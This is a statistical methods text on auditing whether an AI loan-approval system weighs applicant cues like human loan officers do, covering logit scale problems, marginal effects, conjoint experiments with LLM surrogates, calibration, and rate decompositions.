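Hoetker measured how often these methods mislead by simulating data for two groups with identical underlying weights. With 1,000 cases, the conventional comparison of logit coefficients produced a false difference in 22% of the datasets when one group's scale was 20% larger, and in 68% when it was 40% larger. Allison's overall test produced false differences in about 5%, the intended rate.

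The conventional approach can also hide a real difference. Hoetker simulated data in which one group had a 25% larger underlying weight on a cue and three times the residual variation, then fitted a single logit model with an interaction between the cue and the group. The interaction was significant in the correct direction in only 4 of 1,000 datasets, and in the wrong direction in 94.

Allison's test also misses many real differences. With 500 cases per group and a 40% difference in scale, it detected a 10% difference in one underlying weight in 22% of the datasets, a 20% difference in 62% and a 30% difference in 89%. Those datasets had only two cues, both with strong effects. With 300 files and a dozen cues, an auditor will probably miss more, and so can conclude little from a p-value of 0.13 about whether the officers and the AI weigh the cues alike.

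Allison also suggested testing whether the scales differ and comparing the coefficients in the conventional way if the difference is not significant. Hoetker found that this test detected a 40% difference in scale only about half the time. If the group with the larger scale also had a 20% larger weight on one cue, the detection rate fell to 25%. The larger scale shrinks the fitted weights, but the larger underlying weight partly offsets this, so the scales appear more similar than they are. After seeing the results, Allison told Hoetker that they "call into question my recommendation." An auditor should therefore let the scales differ even when the test finds no significant difference.

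### Getting the variance equation wrong

Models with several variables in the variance equation have further problems. In *Difficult Choices*, Keele and Park (2006) tested the probit version on simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, with two variables in the choice equation and two others in the variance equation. Even when they fitted the correct model, the standard errors were too small, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values only 82% to 86% of the time.

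They then replaced one variable with an imperfect substitute that had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Using the substitute in the choice equation reduced the estimated weights by 61% and 65%, compared with 8% and 19% in an ordinary probit model with a constant scale. Using it in the variance equation reduced the choice weights by 36%. Leaving a variable out of the variance equation reduced them by about 65%, which was worse than the 50% reduction from ignoring the differences in scale and fitting an ordinary probit model. Williams likewise warns that a misspecified variance equation can be worse than none.

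This was a severe test because, in Keele and Park's data, an increase of one standard deviation in the more important variance variable multiplied the scale by about seven, and the scale varied enormously from case to case. A variance equation that contains only an indicator for the AI is much less demanding to estimate, and the indicator has no measurement error because the auditor knows who made each decision.

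In their results, errors in the variance equation reduced both choice weights by almost exactly the same percentage, whether the substitute was good or poor. The weights were much too small, but the ratio between them was nearly right. This may depend on the variables all being independent, as they were in that design. If large loans make the officers less consistent and loan size is also correlated with income, the ratios could be wrong too.

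Keele and Park recommend bootstrapping to correct the standard errors. The analyst draws thousands of cases at random from the data, with replacement, and refits the model. After repeating this many times, the analyst measures how much the estimates vary. Keele and Park applied this method to a well-known study of abortion attitudes by Alvarez and Brehm, which used the variance equation to show that people with conflicting values answer less predictably. Value conflict had a significant effect on the scale for five of seven survey questions in the original analysis, but for only three when the standard errors were bootstrapped.

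Using more than two outcome categories also helps. With four ordered categories and a correct model, nearly all the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. So if the loan desk records whether an application was a clear approval, a borderline approval, a borderline refusal or a clear refusal, an auditor shouldn't reduce this to approved or refused. But when the model had the wrong variables, the bias was about as large with four categories as with two.

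### Different scales or different responses

A larger scale produces the same yes-or-no decisions as uniformly smaller weights, so more data and better software would not solve the problem of interpretation. Rohwer (2015), in *A Note on the Heterogeneous Choice Model*, shows that in an important special case the model is just another way to specify an interaction. Keele and Park similarly point out that the variance equation gives the approval probability a particular nonlinear form rather than separately measuring variance.

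Hauser and Andrew's study of American schooling shows how much the interpretation can matter. According to Williams, they modeled six educational transitions, from finishing elementary school to entering graduate school, and found that the effects of family background shrank by a common factor from one transition to the next. A heterogeneous choice model with constant effects and growing residual variation fits the data exactly as well, and implies that the residual standard deviation is about 11 times as large at the last transition as at the first. Williams finds shrinking effects more believable. One reason, which is sensible but comes from outside the model, is that most of the measured background variables vary less at later transitions.

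Tutz accepts that the interpretations are equivalent but still defends the model, because the common factor can describe how decisively a group chooses without reference to a latent score. In the biochemist data, the promotion committees might have had firmer opinions about male candidates than about female candidates with the same record. That would produce the same coefficients as more varied careers among the women, but the cause would be how the committees judged the candidates.

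The model can also need fewer parameters than one with interactions. When analysing a survey on whether sport is important in life, Tutz replaced five interactions between sex and other characteristics with one scale factor, and the simpler model balanced fit and complexity better. The women's estimated scale was 1.62 times the men's, so age, family size and marital status had weaker effects on the women's answers.

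Tutz decides which interactions to leave out by fitting an ordinary logit model and dropping those that are not significant. Tutz argues that this avoids having to know in advance that an underlying weight is equal in both groups. But the ordinary model assumes equal scales, and a missing interaction in that model means that the two groups' fitted weights are equal. If the scales differ, equal fitted weights imply unequal underlying ones. In the sports survey, the estimated difference in scale depends heavily on which interactions are dropped. In an intermediate model that kept the interaction between sex and marital status, the women's scale was only 1.11 times the men's, and the difference was not significant.

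The model also tends to attribute real differences in response to differences in scale. Allison notes that if all of the women's true weights were 40% lower than the men's, the test would be unlikely to find any difference, however large the sample. The same problem could easily mislead an audit when only some of the weights differ. Suppose an AI has the same residual variation as the officers and gives arrears the same weight, but responds twice as strongly to nine other cues. A model that holds those nine underlying weights equal will estimate the AI's scale and its weight on arrears at half the officers' values. An auditor who took this estimate literally would wrongly conclude that the AI underweights arrears relative to the officers.

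The auditor can conclude that arrears, relative to the other nine cues, count half as much for the AI as for the officers. The auditor would need separate evidence about the scale to say which weights changed in absolute terms. Querying the AI repeatedly can provide some of that evidence for the AI, but the officers' old files contain only one decision on each application.

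## Average marginal effects

An auditor can avoid having to separate weights from scale by estimating how much each cue changes the probability of approval. Mood (2017) observed that researchers using logit models had increasingly been reporting such effects instead of odds ratios since 2010, although many did not yet understand the reason for the change.

### From weights to changes in probability

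The usual summary is the average marginal effect. For a yes-or-no cue, the auditor takes a set of cases and uses the fitted model to predict each one twice, with the cue set to 1 and with it set to 0. The other cues stay as they are. The average marginal effect is the average difference between the two predictions:

average marginal effect = (1/n) × Σᵢ [P(approval | cue = 1, other cues of case i) - P(approval | cue = 0, other cues of case i)]

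Suppose the four kinds of applicant at the loan desk are equally common. Arrears lower the officers' approval probability from 0.50 to 0.27 for applicants without high income, and from 0.62 to 0.38 for applicants with it. The average drop is 0.24. The same calculation for the other cue and the two AI systems gives:

| Decider | High income | Arrears | Arrears effect divided by income effect |
|---|---|---|---|
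| Officers | 0.12 | -0.24 | -2.1 |
| AI A | 0.24 | -0.62 | -2.6 |
| AI B | 0.12 | -0.06 | -0.5 |

These numbers require no assumption about the scale, because every combination of underlying weights and scale that fits A's decisions implies the same approval probabilities. (The percentages that Mao and Zhao call marginal effects are different, because they average over no cases.)

Average effects are also less sensitive than fitted weights to missing information. When the officers phoned employers and nobody recorded the replies, the fitted weight of high income fell from 1 to 0.80. High income raises the probability of approval by 0.23 for applicants with weak references and 0.15 for those with strong ones, an average of 0.19. An auditor who can't see the references would find approval rates of 0.50 for applicants without high income and 0.69 for those with it, which also differ by 0.19.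 This agreement depends on the references being unrelated to income. A missing factor that correlates with income would distort the average effect as well.

Pooling several officers doesn't distort the average marginal effect either, if they decide similar cases. The lenient officer's approval rate rises by 0.10 with the cue x and the strict officer's by 0.38, and the pooled rate rises by 0.24, exactly the average. By contrast, the pooled logit weight was only about half of each officer's.

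Average effects don't show whether two deciders make the same trade-off. A and the officers make the same one, yet A's effects are two to three times as large. If A has the officers' underlying weights, the difference is entirely because A decides more consistently. The larger effects are real, and being in arrears hurts an applicant's chances much more when A decides. But an auditor who saw only the effects could easily conclude that A had different priorities.

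Dividing one effect by the other does not quite solve this, since the ratio is -2.1 for the officers and -2.6 for A. The ratios differ because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A approves only 2% of applicants who have arrears and do not have a high income, so adding 2 to their log-odds for high income raises their approval probability by only 10 percentage points.

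For a continuous cue, such as income in dollars, the auditor can instead measure the effect of a very small step. The change in probability per unit is then b × p × (1 - p), where b is the fitted weight and p is the approval probability. Averaging over the same cases multiplies every weight by the same number, so the ratio of two such effects equals the trade-off ratio exactly, without the distortion that larger steps caused at the loan desk.

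### Strictness and case mix

Two deciders can have identical weights and very different average effects. The AI with the officers' weights and an intercept of -3 refuses almost everyone, so high income adds only 0.02 to its approval probability on average, and arrears subtract only 0.04. *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (Long, 2009) makes this point about any two groups that share a weight but have different intercepts. An auditor who compared 0.02 with the officers' 0.12 might report that the AI neglects income, when it differs only in being stricter. Reporting the overall approval rates next to the effects makes this mistake less likely.

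The effects also depend on the case mix. High income adds 0.38 to A's approval probability for applicants without arrears and 0.10 for applicants with them. The average effect is therefore 0.35 at a branch where 10% of applicants are in arrears and 0.21 at one where 60% are. The officers' average effect barely changes, from 0.12 to 0.11, because their approval probabilities stay in the middle of the range, where the logit curve is close to a straight line.

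Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, illustrate the problem using the risk of diabetes, which rises with age until the early seventies and then falls. They plot a group of white people with an average age of 60 and a group of nonwhite people with an average age of 75. Five more years of age raise the risk by an average of 0.03 in the white group and by almost nothing in the nonwhite group. In the nonwhite group, the increases among younger members cancel the decreases among older ones. The averages differ mainly because the groups differ in age, since at age 60 the effect is 0.03 for white people and 0.04 for nonwhite people.

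An auditor can fit one model to the officers' decisions and another to the AI's, then average each model's marginal effects over the same set of applications, such as those the bank received last year. Differences in case mix then can't explain a difference between the average effects.

The comparison still depends on the choice of common set. If 10% of the set are in arrears, A's income effect is 2.9 times the officers', and if 60% are, it is 1.9 times. The sensible choice is usually the applications that the bank expects the AI to decide. But a common set can't supply evidence about kinds of applicants the officers never saw. If they never saw an applicant with both high income and arrears, the model predicts their response to one by assuming that the two cues don't interact.

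### Testing the difference between two effects

Long and Mustillo test whether an effect differs between two groups by subtracting one group's effect from the other's and using the delta method to calculate the standard error of the difference. With 300 officer files, divided equally among the four kinds of applicant, each of the officers' average effects has a standard error of about 0.055. The uncertainty in A's effects is negligible because they are based on 30,000 decisions. The income effects differ by 0.13, or 2.3 standard errors, and the arrears effects differ by 0.38, or about seven standard errors.

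Such a test can easily disagree with a test of the coefficients. Long and Mustillo fitted logit models of diabetes to survey data on 16,226 Americans, nearly all aged 50 or over, with separate weights for white and nonwhite respondents:

| | Weight: white | Weight: nonwhite | p-value for the difference | Average effect: white | Average effect: nonwhite | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
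| Obese | 1.163 | 0.740 | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.41 |
| Female | -0.400 | -0.079 | 0.009 | -0.051 | -0.015 | 0.09 |
| Five years older | several terms | several terms | 0.38 or higher | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.002 |

The coefficients suggest that obesity matters much more for white people, but the average effects are similar. This is possible because diabetes was less common among white respondents. With other characteristics at their averages, obesity raised the probability of diabetes from 10.7% to 27.8% for white women and from 23.3% to 38.9% for nonwhite women. The odds tripled for white women and only doubled for nonwhite women, but the probability rose by similar amounts, 17 and 16 percentage points.

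Age shows the opposite pattern. None of the weights involving age differed significantly, but its average effects did. Some of that difference may come from the case mix, since the p-value rises to 0.17 when both groups are compared at the average values of the other variables.

The p-value of 0.41 for obesity implies a 95% interval for the difference from about -0.03 to 0.07. The effect could be somewhat smaller for white people or almost 50% larger, so the p-value doesn't show that the effects are equal.

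Long and Mustillo also applied Allison's approach to the same data. When they assumed that income had the same underlying weight in both groups, the weights for obesity hardly differed (p = 0.81). When they instead assumed equal weights for all the terms involving age and physical activity, the difference was close to significant (p = 0.06). They also tried assuming equal weights for obesity alone, and the average effects were the same as when they assumed equal weights for income alone.

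They conclude that comparisons of probabilities are more useful in most applications. This is convincing for questions about who gets diabetes or who gets a loan, but an auditor who wants to know how much extra income makes up for arrears still needs a ratio of weights.

### The linear probability model as a shortcut

A quicker way to estimate effects on probabilities is to fit an ordinary linear regression to the yes-or-no decisions. Economists call this a linear probability model. Each coefficient is an estimated change in the approval probability, so the auditor doesn't need to convert log-odds.

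If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the shortcut gives exactly the average effects in the first table, which are 0.12 and -0.24 for the officers and 0.24 and -0.62 for A. Its predictions for the officers are within half a percentage point of their actual approval probabilities, but all four of its predictions for A are off by about seven points. For applicants with arrears and no high income, A's predicted approval probability is -5%.

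The coefficients can also differ from the average effects when the cues are correlated. Suppose half of the applicants are in arrears, and 90% of those without arrears have high income, compared with 50% of those with arrears. The average effect of high income on A's decisions is still 0.24, but the linear coefficient is 0.18. The coefficient is lower because linear regression gives more influence to groups in which income varies more. Here, income varies more among the applicants in arrears, and it has little effect on A's decisions about them.

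*Comparing linear probability model coefficients across groups* (Holm, Ejrnæs and Karlson, 2015) shows that two groups can have different coefficients for reasons other than a difference in effects. The groups can also differ in scale, in the distribution of the predictor, or in how much the limits of 0 and 1 cut off the outcome. The linear probability model therefore has most of the problems of average marginal effects and some others. It works best in a balanced factorial design, where the auditor can also check its results against simple approval rates.

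### Effects in conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people typically choose between two profiles, such as two job applicants or two immigrants, whose attributes the researcher assigns at random. Political scientists usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, averaged over the other attributes and the competing profile. The AMCE is an average marginal effect over the profiles in the experiment. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate it from differences in choice rates, without a logit model.

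A marginal mean is the rate at which people choose, or approve, profiles with a given level, and an AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. In the balanced loan data, the officers approve 50% of applicants with high income and 38% of the others, while A approves 50% and 26%. The effects are therefore 0.12 for the officers and 0.24 for A. The marginal means also show that, on average, A approves applicants with high income at the same rate as the officers and approves fewer of the others.

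Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, warn against using AMCEs to compare how much two groups favor something. The comparison depends on the reference level, so the difference between the groups can have an arbitrary sign, size and significance. Suppose the officers and an AI approve applicants at these rates:

| Housing | Officers | AI |
|---|---|---|
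| Owns a home | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Rents | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lives with family | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The officers and the AI both approve half of all renters, but their average marginal effects for renting differ. With homeowners as the reference, renting has an effect of -0.10 for the officers and -0.20 for the AI, which makes the AI seem harsher on renters. With people who live with family as the reference, the effects are 0.10 and 0.20, which makes the AI seem kinder to renters. Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means, along with a single test of whether the groups differ on any level.

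Marginal means are easiest to compare when each decision is a choice between two profiles, because the overall selection rate is then 50% for every decision-maker. When each application is approved or rejected separately, a stricter AI will have lower marginal means on almost every attribute level, regardless of the weight it gives to renting.

An AMCE also depends on the case mix, which in an experiment is the distribution of the profiles. Most experiments give every profile equal weight, according to *Why Conjoint Results Depend on Profile Distribution*, PoliSciData's summary of a 2022 paper by De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai. Real applicants are rarely distributed so evenly, so an effect measured over such profiles may differ from the effect at the bank.

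### Inconsistent answers shrink the effects

Conjoint effects also reflect how consistently people answer, in addition to what they prefer. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint studies with new respondents and repeated each person's first question a few moments later. People chose the same profile again only 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73% to 81% across the studies. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repeated question.

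Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one profile but reports the other with probability τ. If these errors are unrelated to the preferences, every AMCE shrinks by a factor of 1 - 2τ. Two answers to the same question agree with probability 1 - 2τ(1 - τ), so the shrinkage follows from the repeat rate:

1 - 2τ = √(2 × repeat rate - 1)

At a repeat rate of 77%, the factor is 0.73. An AI that had the same preferences as these people but made no errors would therefore have effects about 36% larger than theirs.

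The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose an attribute has an effect of 0.15 for people who repeat 77% of their choices, and 0.18 for an AI that repeats 98%. The AI appears to respond more strongly, but dividing each effect by its own factor gives 0.20 for the people and 0.18 for the AI. An auditor who wants to compare preferences should use the corrected figures. The uncorrected figures describe how the deciders treat applicants, including the effects of their errors.

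### Six human studies repeated with language models

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test we have of whether LLMs reproduce human conjoint effects. It covers six published studies with 13 experimental setups, on climate migration, climate agreements, immigration, housing, candidates' gender and women in politics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in place of the human participants. Each simulated respondent received a real participant's demographic details and, where the records allowed, the same pairs of profiles that participant had seen. All six studies were simulated at a temperature of 0.5, and four were also simulated at 0 and 1.

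Hung and colleagues set thresholds for how closely the models' AMCEs had to match the human ones:

| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the effects have the same sign? | More than 70% of attribute levels | Usually met, or close |
| Do they follow the same pattern? | Correlation reliably above 0.7 | Strong for climate agreements and immigration, weak for candidates' gender and climate migration in the US |
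| How large is the typical error? | Root mean squared error below 0.05 | Often missed |
| Do the estimates fall within the human 95% intervals? | More than 70% of them | Rarely met |
| Do effects match when another attribute is held fixed, or within subgroups? | The same tests | Signs often near the threshold, other measures weaker and more uneven |
| Do the models agree with each other? | Variation between models no larger than sampling error | Many estimates failed in every study |
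| Do temperatures agree, with the model fixed? | The same | Much less variation, close to none for women in politics |

The models were therefore much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. The threshold for the typical error was undemanding. It was set at 0.05, the median effect size in a review of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments, so a model could pass while being wrong by as much as a typical human effect. Errors were smaller and steadier in the immigration study than in the others, but no model met the threshold even there.

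The requirement to fall within the human intervals is harder to interpret, because it becomes stricter as the human sample grows. The climate agreements study had 34,000 observations, so its intervals were fairly narrow, and the models did poorly on this requirement even though they got nearly all the signs right. The same errors might have passed in a small study with wider intervals.

The subgroup results were worst for housing, where the median correlation with the human effects was below zero in some analyses. The original data for the housing study don't record which profiles appeared together, so the models may not have faced the same choices as the people.

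In all 13 setups, all five models passed one set of tests, which checked whether they chose profiles with each attribute level about as often as people did. These tests are easy to pass. One required the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to stay below 0.3. If people chose the younger of two candidates 80% of the time and a model chose at random, the distance would be only 0.23. The correlation test is also easy to pass when attributes have different numbers of levels, because each of two genders will appear in about half of the chosen profiles and each of ten countries in about a tenth, whatever the decider prefers. The same models fell short of the threshold for matching individual people's choices in every setup where Hung and colleagues could test this.

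How closely a new sample of people reproduces the original results is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement. When Clayton and colleagues reran these six studies and two others, the median correlation between the original and repeated AMCEs was 0.9. The LLMs sometimes came close to this and sometimes showed no significant correlation.

Hung and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because the published findings may have been in the models' training data. That is reasonable for the five models they tested, but they left out advanced reasoning models because of cost, so the results may not apply to newer models that reason before they choose.

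Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar pattern in an experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. LLMs reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes varied between models. The answers were ratings from 0 to 10, so the lack of a unit in yes-or-no decisions cannot be the only reason LLMs get magnitudes wrong.

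Differences in consistency might still explain part of the gap in the conjoint studies. If a model shared people's preferences but made fewer errors, all of its effects would be too large by about the same factor. The correlation would then be high and the signs right, but the typical error would be large. This is roughly what happened with climate agreements, but not with candidates' gender, where even the pattern of the effects was different. Plotting the models' effects against the human ones would show whether a single factor accounts for the errors in each study, but Hung and colleagues do not report that factor.

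## Comparing predicted decisions on the same cases

Average marginal effects describe how deciders respond to one cue at a time, but an applicant whom the AI refuses will want to know whether the officers would have approved the same application. An auditor can estimate this by comparing the AI's and the officers' approval probabilities for whole applications. As Long and Mustillo point out, this comparison, like average marginal effects, needs no assumption about the scale. But two deciders can agree about one kind of applicant and differ sharply about another, so the auditor has to specify which applications the comparison covers.

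### Building the comparison

The auditor first fits a model to the officers' decisions and checks its calibration. A model is calibrated if the officers approved about 30% of the applications to which it gives a 30% chance of approval, and likewise for other probabilities. This check works best on applications that the auditor did not use to fit the model. Suppose the model gives 60 such applications an average approval probability of 27%, but the officers approved 25 of them, or 42%. If the model were right, the approval rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is probably not due to chance.

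The auditor has to check approval rates for combinations of cues as well as the overall rate. Logistic regression without a penalty always reproduces the overall approval rate in the data it was fitted to, and the rate for each yes-or-no cue in the model. Suppose the officers are more forgiving of arrears when the applicant has a high income. A model without an interaction between arrears and income will still give the right approval rate for applicants in arrears overall, but it will predict too few approvals for those with high incomes and too many for the others.

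The auditor then chooses a common set of applications, as for average marginal effects, and predicts the officers' approval probability for each. For the AI, the auditor can fit a second model or submit the applications directly. Direct queries are usually better because they also capture behavior that a weighted sum of the cues would miss. To estimate the AI's approval probability for a single application, the auditor can repeat the query. If the AI approves the application half the time, 100 queries give a standard error of 0.05. Querying 300 different applications once each estimates their average approval rate with a standard error below 0.03.

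In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly to choose between two life stories. They kept one person's income and age at death fixed, tried 100 combinations for the other person, and asked about each combination 50 times. The probability of choosing the second life generally rose with that person's income and longevity, but much more smoothly for some pairs of stories than for others.

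They also found that GPT-4o's reported probabilities were least reliable when the model was undecided. Swapping the order of the stories changed the probabilities by about 11 percentage points when the model was at least 80% sure, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% sure. Repeating an identical prompt changed them by only about 3.5 points. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI's probability is above or below 0.5 should therefore vary the prompt's wording and order as well as repeat it.

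### Mapping the difference

This table shows the difference between each AI's approval probability and the officers' at the loan desk. The 95% intervals assume 75 officer files of each kind and so many AI decisions that only the officers' probabilities are uncertain:

| Applicant | Officers | AI A minus officers | AI B minus officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 | 0.00 (-0.10 to 0.10) | 0.00 (-0.10 to 0.10) |
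| High income only | 0.62 | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.35) | 0.00 (-0.10 to 0.10) |
| Arrears only | 0.27 | -0.25 (-0.34 to -0.17) | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.25) |
| High income and arrears | 0.38 | -0.26 (-0.35 to -0.16) | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) |

The average absolute difference from the officers' predictions is 0.19 for A and 0.09 for B. But A is always on the same side of 0.5 as the officers, because its log-odds are four times theirs and so have the same sign. B is on the opposite side when an applicant has both high income and arrears. The officers approve 38% of these applicants (interval 28% to 47%), and B approves 56%.

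Which AI is the better replacement depends on how the bank will use it. If the bank runs the AI many times on each application and follows the majority, A will reach whichever decision the officers reach more often. If the bank runs the AI once on each application, B's approval rates will be closer than A's to the officers' for most kinds of applicant.

The comparison also includes the intercept, which trade-off ratios leave out, so it would detect an AI that weighs the cues as the officers do but is much stricter.

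If a cue is continuous, the auditor can plot the difference against it. Long and Mustillo did this for the probability of diabetes among white and nonwhite Americans, holding the other characteristics at their averages. The probability was lower for white people at every age. The gap was about 0.04 at age 50, grew to 0.12 at 75 and shrank to 0.08 at 90, where it was no longer significant. At the average age, the gap also varied with gender and obesity. It was 0.126 among women who were not obese, but 0.044 and not significant among obese men.

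One significant gap and one insignificant gap may not differ significantly from each other, so Long and Mustillo tested the difference between gaps directly. The racial gap among obese people was 0.068 larger for women than for men (p = 0.02), but the gap did not differ significantly between women and men who were not obese.

### Equal approval rates with different decisions

An auditor who compares only average approval rates can miss large differences. Suppose every applicant at one branch has a high income and half of them are in arrears. The officers and A would each approve 500 of every 1,000 applicants:

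| Applicants | Officers approve | A approves |
|---|---|---|
| 500 without arrears | 311 | 440 |
| 500 with arrears | 189 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

A's 129 extra approvals among applicants without arrears exactly offset its 129 extra refusals among those with arrears.

When all the disagreements between two decision-makers go in the same direction, the gap between their acceptance rates equals the share of cases on which they disagree. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) had an LLM accept or reject papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, using the same reviews and guidelines as the metareviewers, who weigh up the reviews. Where people appeared to have written the metareviews without much help from an LLM, they accepted 40.7% of the papers and the LLM accepted 17.6%. The people had accepted every paper that the LLM accepted, so they and the LLM disagreed on 23.1% of the papers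 and agreed on the other 76.9%.

The LLM appears to rank papers much as people do but apply a stricter standard, though this isn't proven. To test it, an auditor could ask the LLM for scores, lower the cutoff until it accepted 40.7% of the papers, and check whether people had also accepted the additional ones.

The same distinction arises when a single system decides different versions of the same case. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used two LLMs to rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles, such as that of an older or a college-educated person, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. In a test on 1,000 new complaints, the average differences between groups in how often they received money were all within 0.5 percentage points. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6%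 to 6.3% of the time.

Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the complaints in one standard style before deciding them. This reduced the gap in its decisions between education levels by 94% and between socioeconomic groups by 87%, but the individual decisions did not become more stable. A bank could similarly eliminate a difference in approval rates between groups without making its AI's decisions about individual applicants more consistent.

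Inconsistent deciders will inevitably disagree about some cases. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, two officers who both follow the officers' policy will agree on only 54% of applications, while an officer and A will agree on 60%. A matches an officer's decisions more often than a second officer with the same policy does, because A more reliably makes the decision that officers tend to make. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that two policies are the same.

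### Cases the officers never saw

Predictions of the officers' decisions are least trustworthy for kinds of applicant missing from their files. Suppose the auditor has no files for loan applicants with both high income and arrears, but has 100 for each of the other three kinds of applicant. The model adds the weights for high income and arrears and predicts an approval probability of 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.55.

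That interval is too narrow because it leaves out any interaction between the two cues. If the officers forgive arrears in people with high incomes, an interaction of 1 on the log-odds scale would make the true probability 0.62. If they judge arrears more harshly in such people, an interaction of -1 would make it 0.18. Both values are outside the interval, and the auditor cannot use the existing files to choose between them. More files of the same three kinds would narrow the interval but provide no information about the interaction.

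The calibration check can't reveal this problem either, since it uses the same kinds of files. The auditor should count the officers' files near each application in the common set and mark the parts of the map where there are few or none. For applications in those parts, the auditor can query the AI directly to see what it does, but has to ask the officers to decide some constructed applications to learn what they would do.

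### Separating case mix from policy

Banks often have only two approval rates to compare, such as the officers' rate last year and the AI's rate this year. Some of the difference may come from different mixes of cases. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference into parts. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces the method to questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their age distributions. The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca introduced regression versions in 1973 to study wage differences.

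For a gap in approval rates, Kitagawa's formula is

gap = Σ (average approval rate × difference in share) + Σ (average share × difference in approval rate)

Both sums run over the kinds of applicant. A kind's share is the proportion of all applicants who belong to it, and each average is the mean of the two deciders' values. The first sum is the part due to case mix, and the second is the part due to policy.

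Suppose all the applicants have high incomes, and 20% of those in the officers' files are in arrears, compared with 60% in A's cases. The officers approve 57% overall and A approves 42%, a gap of -15 points. Averaged across A and the officers, the approval rate is 0.75 without arrears and 0.25 with them. The share of applicants in arrears is 0.40 higher in A's cases, so case mix accounts for 0.40 × (0.25 - 0.75), or -20 points. A's approval rate is 0.26 higher than the officers' for applicants without arrears and 0.26 lower for those with them. These groups make up 0.60 and 0.40 of applicants on average across the two sets of cases, so policy accounts for 0.60 × 0.26 - 0.40 × 0.26, or about +5 points.

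A therefore seems slightly more generous than the officers once the auditor allows for the case mix. But this result depends on using an average of the two case mixes. The auditor could instead compare the two policies on the officers' cases or on A's cases:

| Cases used to compare the policies | Part due to case mix | Part due to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' cases | -30 points | +15 points |
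| Average of the two | -20 points | +5 points |
| A's cases | -10 points | -5 points |

All three versions add up to -15 points, but they differ on whether A is more generous or stricter than the officers. This is because A is more generous to applicants without arrears, who are more common in the officers' files, and stricter with those in arrears, who are more common in its own. For an audit, the last row is usually the most useful. It shows that the officers would have approved 48% of A's applicants, while A approved 42%. If A had decided the same applications as the officers, none of the gap would be due to case mix.

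Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and approval rates for each kind of applicant, so a bank can use it without releasing individual files. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression version gives the same results when the outcome is yes or no, all the cues are categorical and the analyst fits a linear probability model. Their example uses a single cue with several categories. For logit models, *Black Lives Matter*, a study of racial differences in oral cancer screening, gives a formula that averages predicted probabilities. The analyst applies one group's model to both groups' cases to measure the effect of case mix, then applies both groups' models to the same cases to measure the rest of the difference.

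*Decomposing mental health inequities* points out that "the rest" also includes the contribution of unobserved factors, so it does not measure policy alone. If A's applicants have weaker employer references than the officers' applicants did, and the references are not in the file, the auditor will count the resulting refusals as a difference in policy.

### The lens model equation

When deciders give ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can also separate different policies from inconsistent use of the same policy. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, describe how Kenneth Hammond proposed this approach to disagreements in 1965. It uses the lens model, in which a judge sees a case only through a set of cues. For two judges who rate the same cases, the lens model equation is

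agreement = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 - R₁²) × √(1 - R₂²)

The auditor fits a linear regression to each judge's ratings, using the same cues for both. The terms are all correlations:

| Term | Correlation between |
|---|---|
| Agreement | the two judges' ratings |
| R₁ and R₂ | each judge's ratings and the predictions of that judge's model |
| G | the predictions of the two models |
| C | the residuals of the two models |

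The equation follows from splitting each judge's ratings into predictions and residuals. If the auditor standardizes the ratings, the predictions have a standard deviation of R and the residuals √(1 - R²). The residuals of a linear regression are uncorrelated with every cue in it, so the residuals from one judge's model are uncorrelated with the other model's predictions. That leaves only the covariance between the predictions, G × R₁ × R₂, and the covariance between the residuals, which is the second term.

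The same level of agreement can therefore have very different causes. In both of these examples C is zero:

| | G | Officer's R | AI's R | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Second AI | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

The first AI weighs the cues just as the officer does, and they disagree because the officer's ratings follow the cues less closely. The second AI and its officer both follow the cues closely but weigh them differently. Retraining the first AI to use different weights would reduce its agreement with the officer, while retraining the second could raise agreement to 0.94.

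Hammond and a colleague called disagreement between judges with the same policy "false disagreement." Inconsistency can also produce "false agreement," when judges with different policies happen to give the same answer.

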